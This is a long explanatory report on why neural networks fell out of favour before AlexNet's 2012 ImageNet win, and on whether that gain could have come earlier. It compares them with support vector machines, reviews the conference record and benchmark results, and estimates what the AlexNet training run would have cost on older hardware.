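# The neglect of neural networks before 2012 and whether easy gains in AI lay unused

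## The 2012 result and what would make it an unused gain

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Researchers built the first ones in the late 1950s, and almost all of today's artificial intelligence relies on them, but for about two decades before 2012 most researchers preferred other methods. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later named AlexNet, in the ImageNet challenge, a yearly competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They won by a wide margin, and the field soon adopted neural networks. Yet the main ideas in AlexNet were more than twenty years old. Either something else had been missing until about 2012, or a large improvement had been available while capable people worked on other things.

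### The result

Entrants in the challenge train their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then test them on new ones. A program may offer five labels for each picture, and its top-5 error is the share of pictures whose correct label is not among the five. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported an error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the second-best team. Their network took five to six days to train on two GTX 580 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were built for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

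The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to the Computer History Museum's account of the project, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). Sutskever, who believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, talked Krizhevsky into the attempt in 2011. Krizhevsky already had GPU code for training this kind of network on a much smaller set of images, and he spent the next year adjusting the network and retraining it. So the five or six days were the length of one run in a project that took an unusually good GPU programmer about a year.

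The headline error rate of 15.3% slightly overstates how well the network did. ImageNet's official results list two entries from Toronto. The one that scored 15.3% used extra pictures from outside the contest's training set, and the one that used only the supplied pictures scored 16.4%. Both entries averaged the outputs of several networks, and a single network scored 18.2%. That was still eight points better than the runner-up, while the next three teams finished within a point of one another, at 26.2%, 27.0% and 27.1%. The organisers' analysis on the ImageNet site also put AlexNet ahead of the second-placed team in nearly all categories.

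It is harder to say how far this departed from the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress at the earlier pace for the raw error rate, four years for its logarithm and six for its reciprocal. But the contest was only two years old, so the trend is a line through two points and none of these figures is very reliable. Krizhevsky and his co-authors also ran their network on the 2010 test set, which allows a more reliable comparison on the same pictures. Its error rate was 17.0%, while the 2010 winner's was 28.2% according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

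### How a neural network learns

Each unit in a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The curve f matters because without it any stack of layers would reduce to one big weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing. In a network for reading handwritten digits, the inputs to the first layer are the brightnesses of the pixels, and the last layer has ten outputs, one for each digit. Training starts from random weights. For each example (or small batch of examples) the program measures how far the output is from the correct answer, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

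new weight = old weight − step size × slope

A weight's slope is how much the error rises per unit increase in that weight. Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the input. Finding them by changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network would take 60 million extra runs for a single adjustment in a network with 60 million weights.

In a toy example, an input of 2 passes through two weights in turn, 0.5 and then 3, with the curve left out. The middle value is 1 and the output is 3. Suppose the right answer is 2 and the error is half the squared difference, or 0.5. At this point the error rises by 1 for each unit of output. The later weight multiplies a middle value of 1, so its slope is 1 × 1 = 1. Each unit of the middle value adds 3 to the output, so the slope there is 1 × 3 = 3. The earlier weight multiplies an input of 2, so its slope is 3 × 2 =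 6. With a step size of 0.01, the later weight becomes 2.99 and the earlier one 0.44. The output falls to 2.63 and the error to 0.20. Working backward reuses slopes already computed, which keeps the amount of computation low in a network of any size.

David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation popular in 1986, but the idea was older. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces it to the control theory of the early 1960s, though its use for machine learning went largely unnoticed then.

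If every unit in a network's first layer connects to every pixel of an image, a layer of a hundred units needs tens of thousands of weights, even for a small picture. The network also has to learn the same shape separately for each place it might appear. Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto before moving to Bell Labs, addressed both problems with what became the convolutional network. Each unit connects only to a small patch of the picture, and all the units in a group share one set of weights, so the weights act as a small learned filter applied at every position.

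Reusing each filter across the image greatly reduces the number of weights the network has to learn. In LeNet-5, the digit reader that LeCun and his colleagues described in 1998, each filter in the first layer covers a patch of 5 × 5 pixels and so has 25 weights and a constant. The layer's six filters have 156 adjustable numbers in total, which are used across 122,304 connections. If the digit moves a few pixels to the right, the pattern of filter outputs moves with it and otherwise stays the same. Between the filtering layers, other layers average neighbouring outputs. This blurs the exact position of each feature, so the network can recognise a seven without its strokes falling on particular pixels. Later filters combine edges and corners into larger shapes. Backpropagation sets all the filters, so engineers don't have to define an edge or a corner.

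### The rival recipe

In most recognition systems, people decided what to measure in an image. LeCun and his colleagues described the usual design as a fixed feature extractor, which reduces the image to a list of measurements, followed by a general-purpose classifier, which learns to sort those lists into categories. Researchers wrote the extractor by hand and spent most of the design effort on it. The system's accuracy depended largely on how well they chose the measurements, and they had to choose again for each new problem.

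For the classifier many of them used a support vector machine (SVM). Given two groups of points, an SVM finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, with a penalty for points that end up too close or on the wrong side. In symbols, it picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where xᵢ is the list of measurements for example i, yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to its group, and C sets the size of the penalty. This function has the shape of a single bowl, so any sound procedure arrives at the same lowest point. A neural network's error has no such shape, and nobody could prove that training would end somewhere good. To a researcher with a taste for guarantees this was a real difference, quite apart from the scores.

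The University of Oxford's 2012 entry is a typical example of the recipe. The team took small patches from all over each photograph at several scales and described each patch by its colour statistics and by SIFT, a standard summary of the directions in which brightness changes. They then fitted 1,024 typical patch patterns to the data and recorded how each photograph's patches departed from them, which gave about 135,000 numbers for each of the two descriptions. They joined the two lists of numbers and trained one SVM per category to separate it from all the others. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, measured the pictures in more ways and used a different linear classifier. Its four entries, which differed in how they combined the measurements, scored between 26.2% and 27.0%.

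The older approach, which relied on hand-designed features, also improved with scale. A team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA entered one system with 64,000 numbers per picture and another with about a million, and the error fell from 33.4% to 27.1%, still far above 16%.

### AlexNet's structure and its predecessor

AlexNet uses no hand-designed measurements. Its input is the raw colour values of a picture cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, with only the average value subtracted. The input passes through five convolutional layers, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, and then three fully connected layers, in which every unit connects to every output of the previous layer. The last layer has 1,000 units, and a formula turns their outputs into a probability for each category. The whole network has about 650,000 units and 60 million weights.

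Most of the network's weights belong to the first fully connected layer, and no convolutional layer holds more than 1% of the total. Yet Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of the convolutional layers made performance worse. This was evidence that depth itself contributed to the result, and not just the number of weights.

A single graphics card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network, so Krizhevsky split the network across two. Each card held half of the filters, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. The third convolutional layer, for example, took input from both cards, but each half of the fourth took input only from its own card. The split network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer. The team also used newer training techniques, chiefly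 ReLU, a simpler function for computing each unit's output, and dropout, a way to keep the network from memorising its examples.

Set beside LeNet-5, the design looks familiar.

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with weights | 7 | 8 |
| Trainable weights | about 60,000 | about 60 million |
| Input | 32 × 32 pixels, one value each (1,024 numbers) | 224 × 224 pixels, three colour values each (150,528 numbers) |
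| Filters in the first layer | 6, covering 5 × 5 pixels | 96, covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours |
| Categories | 10 digits | 1,000 kinds of object |

Banks used LeNet-5 to read millions of cheques. Its successor, AlexNet, had one more layer and a thousand times as many weights, and could classify photographs of objects such as dogs and hammers. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* finds few architectural differences between AlexNet and LeCun's networks of the 1990s, but argues that LeCun could not have trained AlexNet early in that decade. No chip then had the power of a 2012 GPU, and even with a purpose-built supercomputer he would have had too few labelled pictures. That seems right for the early 1990s, but it doesn't cover the years between then and 2012, and AlexNet may well have been trainable in 2003 or 2008.

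### When a gain counts as idle

The claim that a gain "could have come earlier" is too vague to check. In this report, an improvement counts as an unused gain if nobody pursued it for years even though it met four conditions: (1) the ingredients existed, (2) people who wanted the result could afford them, (3) somebody could have known from the evidence of the time that the method would work, and (4) the payoff exceeded the cost.

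All four have to hold together, so the clock starts only when the last of them comes true:

idle time = date of pursuit − latest of the four dates

This rules out some popular versions of the story. Backpropagation was well known from 1986, but the full ImageNet collection dates from 2009, so the exact AlexNet result, with the same network and pictures, could have gone unused for at most about three years. If the gain is instead the broader finding that learned features beat hand-designed ones on ordinary photographs, a smaller network and a smaller collection might have been enough to show it earlier. Much of the disagreement over whether the field was slow arises because people mean different things by the gain.

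Existence and affordability also overlap. Nobody could download a million labelled photographs in 2005, but somebody with enough money could have paid people to label them. An ingredient that was missing but that people knew how to make is best counted as available at the cost of making it. Whether it was affordable then depends on who would be paying. Any university group can afford two gaming cards, but a calculation that needs a national supercomputer may be possible and still too expensive for anybody who would want it for image recognition.

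Whether people could have known in advance is the hardest condition to judge, because we now know the outcome. Hinton had backed neural networks for decades, and he was right, but his conviction through twenty years of mixed results was not evidence that should have persuaded a neutral colleague. Hsu notes that neural networks could not consistently beat other learning methods in those years. They had, however, been used to read cheques, and in 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network that Dan Cireşan and others trained on GPUs in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests on smaller sets of pictures. A fair standard is what a well-informed sceptic could have concluded from such results when they appeared.

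A trial can be worth making without certainty that it will work, as long as the payoff multiplied by the probability of getting it exceeds the cost. If the trial is cheap, a modest chance is enough. Within months of the contest, Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had formed, according to Understanding AI. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the year of work and the equipment cost $200,000. A chance of one in 220 would then have covered the cost for anyone able to collect the whole $44 million. A graduate student in 2006 could not expect that kind of reward. Success would probably have brought a paper that reviewers might not like, and failure would have used up a year of a short career. So a gain can be well worth its cost to a company or to the world and still be a poor bet for the person best placed to try it. The $44 million was also the price after success,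 when rival buyers could see what they were getting.

### The efficient-market argument

In finance, an efficient market is one in which prices already reflect what traders know, because anyone who spots a bargain buys it. A similar argument about AI holds that when many capable people compete for a prize, someone will make any large, easy improvement soon after it becomes possible. On this view, the improvements left at any moment are small, hard or not yet possible, so AI should advance gradually, with each very capable system arriving after one that was only slightly worse.

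The last sentence matters because a world that gets a slightly worse system first has time to react. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defended a closely related view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, and its critic Eliezer Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in a published discussion with him (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano expects steady progress because people who build AI are trying to make it useful, and qualities that people deliberately try to improve tend to rise without great leaps. This is a claim about what is likely, so a single exception would not refute it. Christiano still gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

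AlexNet makes a good test because every entrant in the contest had the same training pictures and received a public score against the same hidden answers. Arguments about unused gains usually lack such a comparison. AlexNet's lead was more than ten times the gap between second and fourth place, but the jump alone doesn't show whether an easy gain had gone unused. If the last ingredient arrived in 2010 and a team used it by 2012, the field worked about as well as anyone could ask, and progress was sudden because the ingredient was new. But if everything was in place by 2004, competent people missed a large and easy gain for eight years.

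The contest may still not have been much of a market. The organisers' slides on the ImageNet site list 107 registrations in 2012 but only 30 submissions, and the results of the main classification task come from six teams, five of which built on hand-designed features. Rivals who all take the same approach will compete hard over tenths of a point, as these did, and may never find out how well a different approach would have worked.

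## How far neural networks fell out of favour, and why

No team entered a deep neural network in the first two ImageNet contests, as Dotan and Milli note in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020). Eleven teams took part in 2010, according to Understanding AI, and the winners of both contests used support vector machines. By then computer vision researchers had largely dismissed neural networks. The extent of the neglect across machine learning as a whole is harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from stories told later by the people who turned out to be right.

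### Measuring the neglect

The most frequently repeated evidence concerns NIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which began as a meeting for neural-network research. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, recalled the organisers pointing out in 2000 that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while mentions of SVMs, Bayesian networks or variational methods were correlated with acceptance. They gave no numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown. The pattern shows that prestige had moved away from neural networks by 2000, but it doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced. Fair reviewers would have produced the same pattern if the strongest groups had already moved to SVMs and newcomers were still submitting routine applications of networks.

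Simard and his co-authors at Microsoft wrote in 2003 that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had been out of favour for about five years. That puts the turn at around 1998, so networks were out of favour in machine learning generally for about fourteen years, until 2012. The period was longer in object recognition, where they had never been the usual tool.

In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton recalled three rejections from those years. NIPS rejected a paper of his because, a friend on the committee explained, it had already accepted one on deep learning and could hardly take two. In about 2009 (Hinton was unsure of the year), Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal submitted a paper to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and a reviewer replied that neural networks had no place there. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, rejected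 a paper from LeCun's group on labelling the parts of a scene, although its results beat the best existing ones. One reviewer complained that the paper taught nothing about computer vision because the system learned everything.

All of these conferences reject most submissions, so a rejection alone means little, and Hinton is not a neutral source. The reasons for the rejections are more telling. If he remembers them correctly, the reviewers at ICML and CVPR objected to the whole approach, and the one at CVPR did so even though the paper had better results. Such reviews also affected people who never submitted anything. Bengio said in an interview, excerpted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, that in the late 1990s and early 2000s he had to twist his students' arms to get them to work on networks, because they were afraid that conferences would reject their papers.

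Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose Swiss institute produced DanNet, objects to how the usual history assigns credit. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015), a response to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton's *Nature* article on deep learning, he complains that the three heavily cite one another. He argues that people who popularise a method should get credit for popularising it, not for inventing it. Schmidhuber has his own claims to credit to defend, but his group did win contests before ImageNet, and the familiar account comes largely from three friends in North America.

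A count of publications should be less biased. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) assembled two collections from Web of Science, a database of academic literature. One holds 106,278 publications that mention neural networks or related terms. The other holds 65,522 that mention terms from symbolic AI, the tradition of programming machines with explicit rules and logic. They then charted how the numbers of cited publications on the two sides compared over time.

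This is a useful record of the rivalry between those two camps, but it can't measure the neglect of neural networks, because "support vector machine" (SVM) is not among the search terms for either collection. If a researcher gave up networks for SVMs in 1998, their later papers would typically appear in neither. The ratio could even have moved in favour of networks while machine-learning researchers were giving them up, if work on expert systems was shrinking faster. The totals also run to February 2018, so they include several years of the boom that followed AlexNet.

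In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) set up a small programme on neural computation and perception, which helped to keep the remaining group together. Hinton led it, and LeCun and Bengio were among its members. Supporting the field took little money, although working in it was risky for a student. The programme paid for regular meetings and some research support on a budget in the hundreds of thousands of Canadian dollars a year. The eight years to 2012 therefore cost less than $8 million, under a fifth of what Google later paid for Hinton's three-person company.

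### The networks that stayed in use

Neural networks remained in use outside the research conferences. At one point LeCun's system read more than 10% of cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by the journalist Cade Metz that Understanding AI quotes. NCR, then a subsidiary of AT&T, built it into machines for banks. For reasons unrelated to the merits of the method, AT&T broke itself up in 1996, the research group scattered, and LeCun spent the next several years largely on image compression.

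Banks also used networks to detect credit-card fraud, and psychologists used them as models of the mind, as Hinton noted in his 2012 course lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*. In speech recognition, Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan built hybrids in the 1990s. A network estimated how likely each short slice of audio was to belong to each speech sound, and a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, combined the estimates into words. The hybrids were competitive with the standard systems, but the standard systems were easier to train across many machines at once, and most of the field stayed with them.

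The most surprising success was in backgammon. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its weights to bring its previous estimate of who would win closer to its new one. After 1.5 million practice games, one version lost a 40-game match against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Attempts to repeat this in chess and Go were much less successful. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice push a self-taught player into a wide variety of positions.

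Chip makers also took an interest in neural networks. Intel's ETANN, from 1989, stored about 10,000 weights as electric charge and ran 64 units in parallel with analogue circuits. It was very fast for its day, and physicists tried using it to sort particle collisions. But analogue circuits are imprecise, there were few other customers, and Intel dropped the chip in the 1990s. Ordinary processors were improving so quickly that a specialised chip lost much of its advantage, and customers who had learned to program it had to start again.

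A well-informed outsider in 1998 could have concluded that neural networks clearly worked and that somebody was paying for them. But every success involved a small input: a single character, a backgammon position, or a fraction of a second of sound. When LeCun and others tried larger and more complex pictures, the results were poor.

### Why the support vector machine won people over

Although Hinton had good reason to play down support vector machines, a rival to neural networks, he conceded in *The ups and downs of back propagation* that they needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory.

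Neural networks took more expertise to set up than SVMs. Simard and colleagues tried to make their convolutional network as simple as possible, but they still had to choose the number of layers, the number of filters in each, the size of the filters, the number of units in the fully connected layer, the spread of the random starting weights, the step size, the rate at which it shrinks, and the error function. Four candidate values for each of these eight settings give 65,536 combinations, which would take about 180 years to try at one training run a day. The usual kind of SVM has two important settings, so trying four values for each takes 16 runs. People who had trained many networks could avoid an exhaustive search because they knew roughly which values to try, but people without that experience were stuck.

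Failures were also hard to interpret. A network starts from random weights, so two training runs can end with different weights. Simard and colleagues added that learning algorithms tend to tolerate programming errors, so a faulty implementation may still give reasonable results. A researcher with a mediocre network therefore couldn't easily tell whether the idea was bad, the settings were wrong or the code had a bug. Backpropagation's own inventors had this problem. Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams worked out the method in 1981, found that it did badly on the first problem they tried, and put it aside. When Hinton tried it on the same problem again in 1985, it worked quite well.

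The SVM's theory was attractive because it covered complicated boundaries as well as straight ones. To draw a curved boundary, an SVM scores a new example x by comparing it with the training examples:

score(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here K measures how alike two examples are, yᵢ again marks the group of training example i, and training sets b and the weights αᵢ. A common choice is K = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which equals 1 for two identical pictures and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The user picks the penalty C and γ, which sets how quickly K falls. For any permitted K, the training problem keeps its single-bowl shape, so two laboratories with the same data and settings get the same answer.

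Mathematicians could also say something about errors on new examples. In rough form,

error on new examples ≤ share of training examples inside the gap + a term that grows with (R/m)²/n

where R is the spread of the data, m is the distance from the boundary to the edge of the gap, and n is the number of training examples. The number of measurements per example doesn't appear, which is why a team could give an SVM 100,000 measurements per photograph without obviously inviting disaster. Most of the comparable results for networks got worse as the number of weights grew. In practice both sorts of bound were far too loose to predict real error rates. The SVM's bound did at least tell people what to aim for, namely a wide gap.

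Vladimir Vapnik and others developed the SVM at Bell Labs, where LeCun also built his digit readers. In 1995 Vapnik made two bets with Larry Jackel, who ran the adaptive systems research group there. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theoretical explanation of why big networks did well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both lost. Hinton commented that the real limit was practical, because computers and datasets were too small.

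### A close contest on handwritten digits

The two methods were compared most often on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. In a 2003 paper, Simard and colleagues listed published results alongside their own. Most entries used training sets enlarged with altered copies of the digits. Affine changes shift, rotate, stretch or slant the whole digit. Elastic changes, which the paper introduced, push neighbouring pixels in similar random directions to imitate the slight unsteadiness of a hand.

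| Method | Altered copies | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, 1998 | affine | 1.6% |
| SVM | affine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | affine | 0.8% |
| Virtual SVM | affine | 0.6% |
| Two-layer network, 2003 | affine | 1.1% |
| Convolutional network, 2003 | affine | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network, 2003 | elastic | 0.4% |

A plain SVM beat the plain network of 1998. Neither used the two-dimensional layout of the digit images, so both would do just as well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. LeNet-5, which does use the layout, beat both. The virtual SVM, which is trained again after adding altered copies of only those training examples that define the boundary, then overtook LeNet-5. The 2003 convolutional network tied with the virtual SVM at 0.6% error when it used the same kind of altered copies, and moved ahead only with elastic copies.

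On 10,000 test images, 0.6% is 60 mistakes and 0.4% is 40. Chance alone would typically move each count by six or eight, so the gap is only suggestive. A reader in 2003 could fairly have judged the two methods about equal, with a slight edge to the network, which was harder to build. The paper was hardly the work of neural-network partisans, since one of its authors, John Platt, had invented a standard fast method for training SVMs.

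Networks did worse than classical systems at recognising objects in photographs. LeCun, also quoted by Deep Dojo, said that vision datasets at the time had only a few thousand training examples, and that a convolutional network of the late-1980s type would score far lower on them. It would learn the training pictures perfectly but fail on new ones. With later additions to the design, networks did as well as classical systems, or nearly as well. Hinton likewise said that in the 1990s other methods did as well as networks or better on many problems, and were easier for a novice to apply. Both men spent their careers defending networks, so these admissions are better evidence than the complaints about reviewers.

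### How a field's tests come to suit its methods

A tie between two methods on small datasets is weak evidence that they are equally good, because one may gain more from additional data. Dotan and Milli illustrate this with two curves that cross, where one kind of model does better with few examples and the other does better with many. SVMs and similar methods often do better on small datasets, while deep networks usually need large ones, so which looks better depends on the size of the datasets researchers choose for their tests.

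The computation needed can also grow faster with the number of examples for an SVM than for a neural network. An SVM with curved boundaries may have to compare a large share of all pairs of training examples. MNIST's training set contains 1.8 billion pairs, and a set of 1.2 million photographs contains about 720 billion, so twenty times as many examples means four hundred times as many pairs. For a network, one pass through the larger set takes only twenty times as long. (The ImageNet entrants avoided the problem by using straight boundaries on very long lists of measurements.) A laboratory that ran all its comparisons on a few thousand pictures would not have encountered this difference.

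Dotan and Milli argue that the choice of test favours some types of model over others. Researchers who commit to one type pick problems that suit it, improve it when it falls short, and build the tools and datasets it needs. As they become the majority, the field adopts their idea of a good test, which reinforces the model's rise. Dotan and Milli study the rise of deep learning after 2012, when researchers came to judge methods in settings with plenty of data and computing power. Their argument seems to fit the SVM years equally well, though this is an inference. Small benchmarks made SVMs look good, and SVM users had no pressing need for a million labelled pictures. Reviewers who valued proofs gave credit for something that networks couldn't offer, however accurate they were.

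The bias that Dotan and Milli describe probably delayed the decisive comparison more than it distorted the result. Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton built ImageNet without thinking much about neural networks, so the test that overturned the field's preference didn't come from people already committed to the winning method. Teams that used SVMs competed on ImageNet willingly for two years before they lost, and vision researchers had always wanted accuracy on new photographs, whichever method they used.

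### The preference for built-in knowledge

A taste for theory explains why machine-learning researchers liked SVMs, but not why vision researchers fed them hand-designed features. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, offered a more general explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but later it holds progress back, and eventually a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes it. He finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In vision, he says, researchers once programmed machines to look for edges or SIFT features, and convolutional networks made that work obsolete.

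The CVPR reviewer's complaint closely fits Sutton's description. According to Hinton, vision researchers thought they should analyse the task, preferably write down equations, and only then build a program. A system that learned everything from examples left such researchers nothing to contribute, and could seem to leave out the science even if it was more accurate.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton the same month in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that convolutional networks still rely on human knowledge. People designed them to treat a shape as the same wherever it appears, because they knew that this is true of objects. People also label the training pictures and choose the architecture, so the human ingenuity has moved elsewhere. Brooks added that relying on ever more computing power has its own drawbacks. The MNIST results support him up to a point. The steps from the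 two-layer network to the convolutional one and from affine to elastic copies both drew on knowledge of images and handwriting. TD-Gammon is also a mixed case. It learned to play well with only the board position as input, but it reached championship level only after Tesauro added hand-designed features.

Sutton's lesson is also about the long run, but researchers have to publish sooner. If built-in knowledge wins for fifteen years and then loses, a researcher with a three-year grant in year five is right to use it. The essay identifies a real bias, but it would not have helped anyone in 1998 tell whether built-in knowledge would start losing in two years or thirty.

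### Whether leaving was a mistake

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, a reply to a speaker who had compared modern machine learning to alchemy, LeCun wrote that the field abandoned neural networks for over ten years "despite ample empirical evidence" that they worked very well in many situations. He said researchers dropped them because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He compared choosing methods for their theory to looking for lost keys under a street light. A lack of theory, he argued, was never a good reason to drop something that worked, since engineers had telescopes before there was a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics.

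He is right about documents, where the evidence slightly favoured networks and a large business already depended on them. But LeCun himself recalls that networks did much worse than the alternatives on the photograph datasets people had. A vision researcher who considered both the cheque readers and those results had no strong reason to switch to networks.

Leaving the field in the 1990s may also have done less harm than it seems. Hinton judges in hindsight that computers were then thousands of times too slow, and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small, for neural networks to show their strengths. If computers double in speed every eighteen months to two years, a thousandfold improvement takes fifteen to twenty years. Even someone who knew in 1995 that neural networks would eventually succeed would have had to wait most of that time for fast enough computers.

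Researchers had less excuse for not revisiting neural networks in the 2000s, and the MNIST results were the best reason to do so. With affine copies, the two-layer network's error fell from 1.6% in 1998 to 1.1% in 2003, although the design was nearly the same. Simard and colleagues suggested two causes. Computers had become about thirty times faster since the earlier experiments, which made hundreds of passes through the data practical, and a different error function made training quicker. In their runs with elastic copies, the new error function lowered the error rate by 0.2 points. If it helped about as much here, longer training on faster machines accounted for most of the remaining improvement. They also suspected that some of the "arcane black magic" for which networks were notorious had only been a way of coping with slow computers.

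In 2003 anyone could read about a method for recognising digits that improved as computers did, without any new ideas about digits. This didn't prove it would work on photographs. Vision researchers regarded digits as a toy problem, and error rates near 1% left little room to see a trend. A cautious sceptic might have put the chance of success on photographs within ten years at one in ten.

At odds of one in ten, most individual researchers should still have chosen SVMs. But those odds justified much more support for neural networks across the field than a handful of laboratories and some Canadian funding for meetings. The hundredth group to refine SVMs adds very little, while the first group to try a large network on a large set of photographs might discover something important. However, nobody allocates a whole field's effort, and reviewers judge papers one at a time by the majority's standards.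 If Hinton's account is accurate, those standards did the most avoidable damage at CVPR, because the reviewers there could already see how well the network performed.

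## Computing power: when a run of this size became affordable

Hinton judged that the computers of the 1990s were thousands of times too slow for neural networks, which is easy to check for AlexNet. Krizhevsky and his co-authors described the network in enough detail for anyone to count the arithmetic operations and estimate roughly how long the run would have taken, and what it would have cost, on any earlier machine. The operations are counted in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

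### Counting the arithmetic

Every connection in a neural network takes two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. In AlexNet's first layer, each filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or 363 numbers. The network applies 96 of these filters at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions, which makes 363 × 96 × 3,025 ≈ 105 million connections. The other four convolutional layers add 560 million and the three fully connected layers add 59 million, for a total of about 724 million. The convolutional layers hold about 4% of the weights but account for 92% of the arithmetic, because the network reuses each filter at every position.

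That is the cost of one forward pass, from picture to answer. Training also needs a backward pass, in which backpropagation finds the slopes for each layer's weights and for its inputs. Each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, so a full training step costs three times as much as a forward pass. (The first layer can skip its inputs, since nobody adjusts the pixels, but this saves only about 5%.) The network went through the 1.2 million training pictures about 90 times:

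724 million × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives the same total and aims for estimates that are right to within a factor of two or three.

The running time provides a check. A GTX 580 has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second, according to Epoch AI, and two of them ran for between five and six days. At the midpoint of 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, the most they could have done is

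2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The run therefore used about 31% of the cards' theoretical capacity. That is believable, since Epoch AI measured between 30% and 75% for various convolutional networks on single cards, and Krizhevsky's two cards also had to exchange results. Together, his cards sustained about a trillion FLOP per second.

### The same run on older machines

No real program reaches a chip's advertised peak speed, so measurements are a better basis for estimates. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) provide good ones in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. They trained two-layer networks on unlabelled data using a GTX 280, which Nvidia had released in 2008. Their largest network had 45 million weights and took 1,726 seconds to process a million examples. Their method uses each weight about five times per example, at two FLOP a time, so the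 card must have sustained roughly 260 billion FLOP per second. At that speed, AlexNet's run would have taken three weeks.

The GeForce 8800 GTX, which Nvidia released in November 2006, had a peak of 346 billion FLOP per second. If a program used 30% of that, the run would have taken about seven weeks.

The estimate for an ordinary processor is based on the machine that Raina and colleagues used for comparison. It had two cores running at 3.16 GHz, and the group's timings imply that it sustained about 14 billion FLOP per second on medium-sized layers but less than 4 billion on the largest. A good desktop processor of 2006 had a similar design but ran at about 2.4 GHz, so the speeds in the table are a quarter lower.

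The last machine is ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States to simulate nuclear weapons. In 1997 it became the fastest computer in the world. It had more than 9,000 Pentium Pro processors and, in its full form, a peak speed of about 1.8 trillion FLOP per second. It cost around $50 million.

| Machine | Assumed speed (billion FLOP per second) | Time for one run | Price | Memory |
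|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580s, 2012 | 990 | 5.5 days | $600–1,000 | 2 × 3 GB |
| One GTX 280, 2009 | 260 | 21 days | about $400 | 1 GB |
| One GeForce 8800 GTX, 2006 | 105 | 52 days | about $600 | 768 MB |
| Core 2 Duo desktop PC, 2006 | 3–11 | 500–2,000 days | about $1,000 | about 2 GB |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 540 | 10 days | about $50 million | about 1.2 TB |

Everything below the first row is an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The times also leave out memory limits, which were the more serious problem on the older cards. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 megabytes. Training also has to store a slope for each weight and a running average of its recent changes, which brings the total to 720 megabytes before the network processes any pictures. That alone would have almost filled an 8800 GTX, and Krizhevsky needed more than 3 gigabytes in practice.

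One way around this was to spread the network over more cards. Matching Krizhevsky's 6 gigabytes would have taken six GTX 280s, at about $2,400, or eight 8800 GTXs, at about $4,800, plus a few computers to hold them. The extra cards would also have shortened the run, though they would have spent much of their time waiting for one another. By 2009 a buyer could also get a 4-gigabyte card at a higher price. Another way was to use a smaller network, such as Krizhevsky's one-card version, which was only 1.2 points less accurate.

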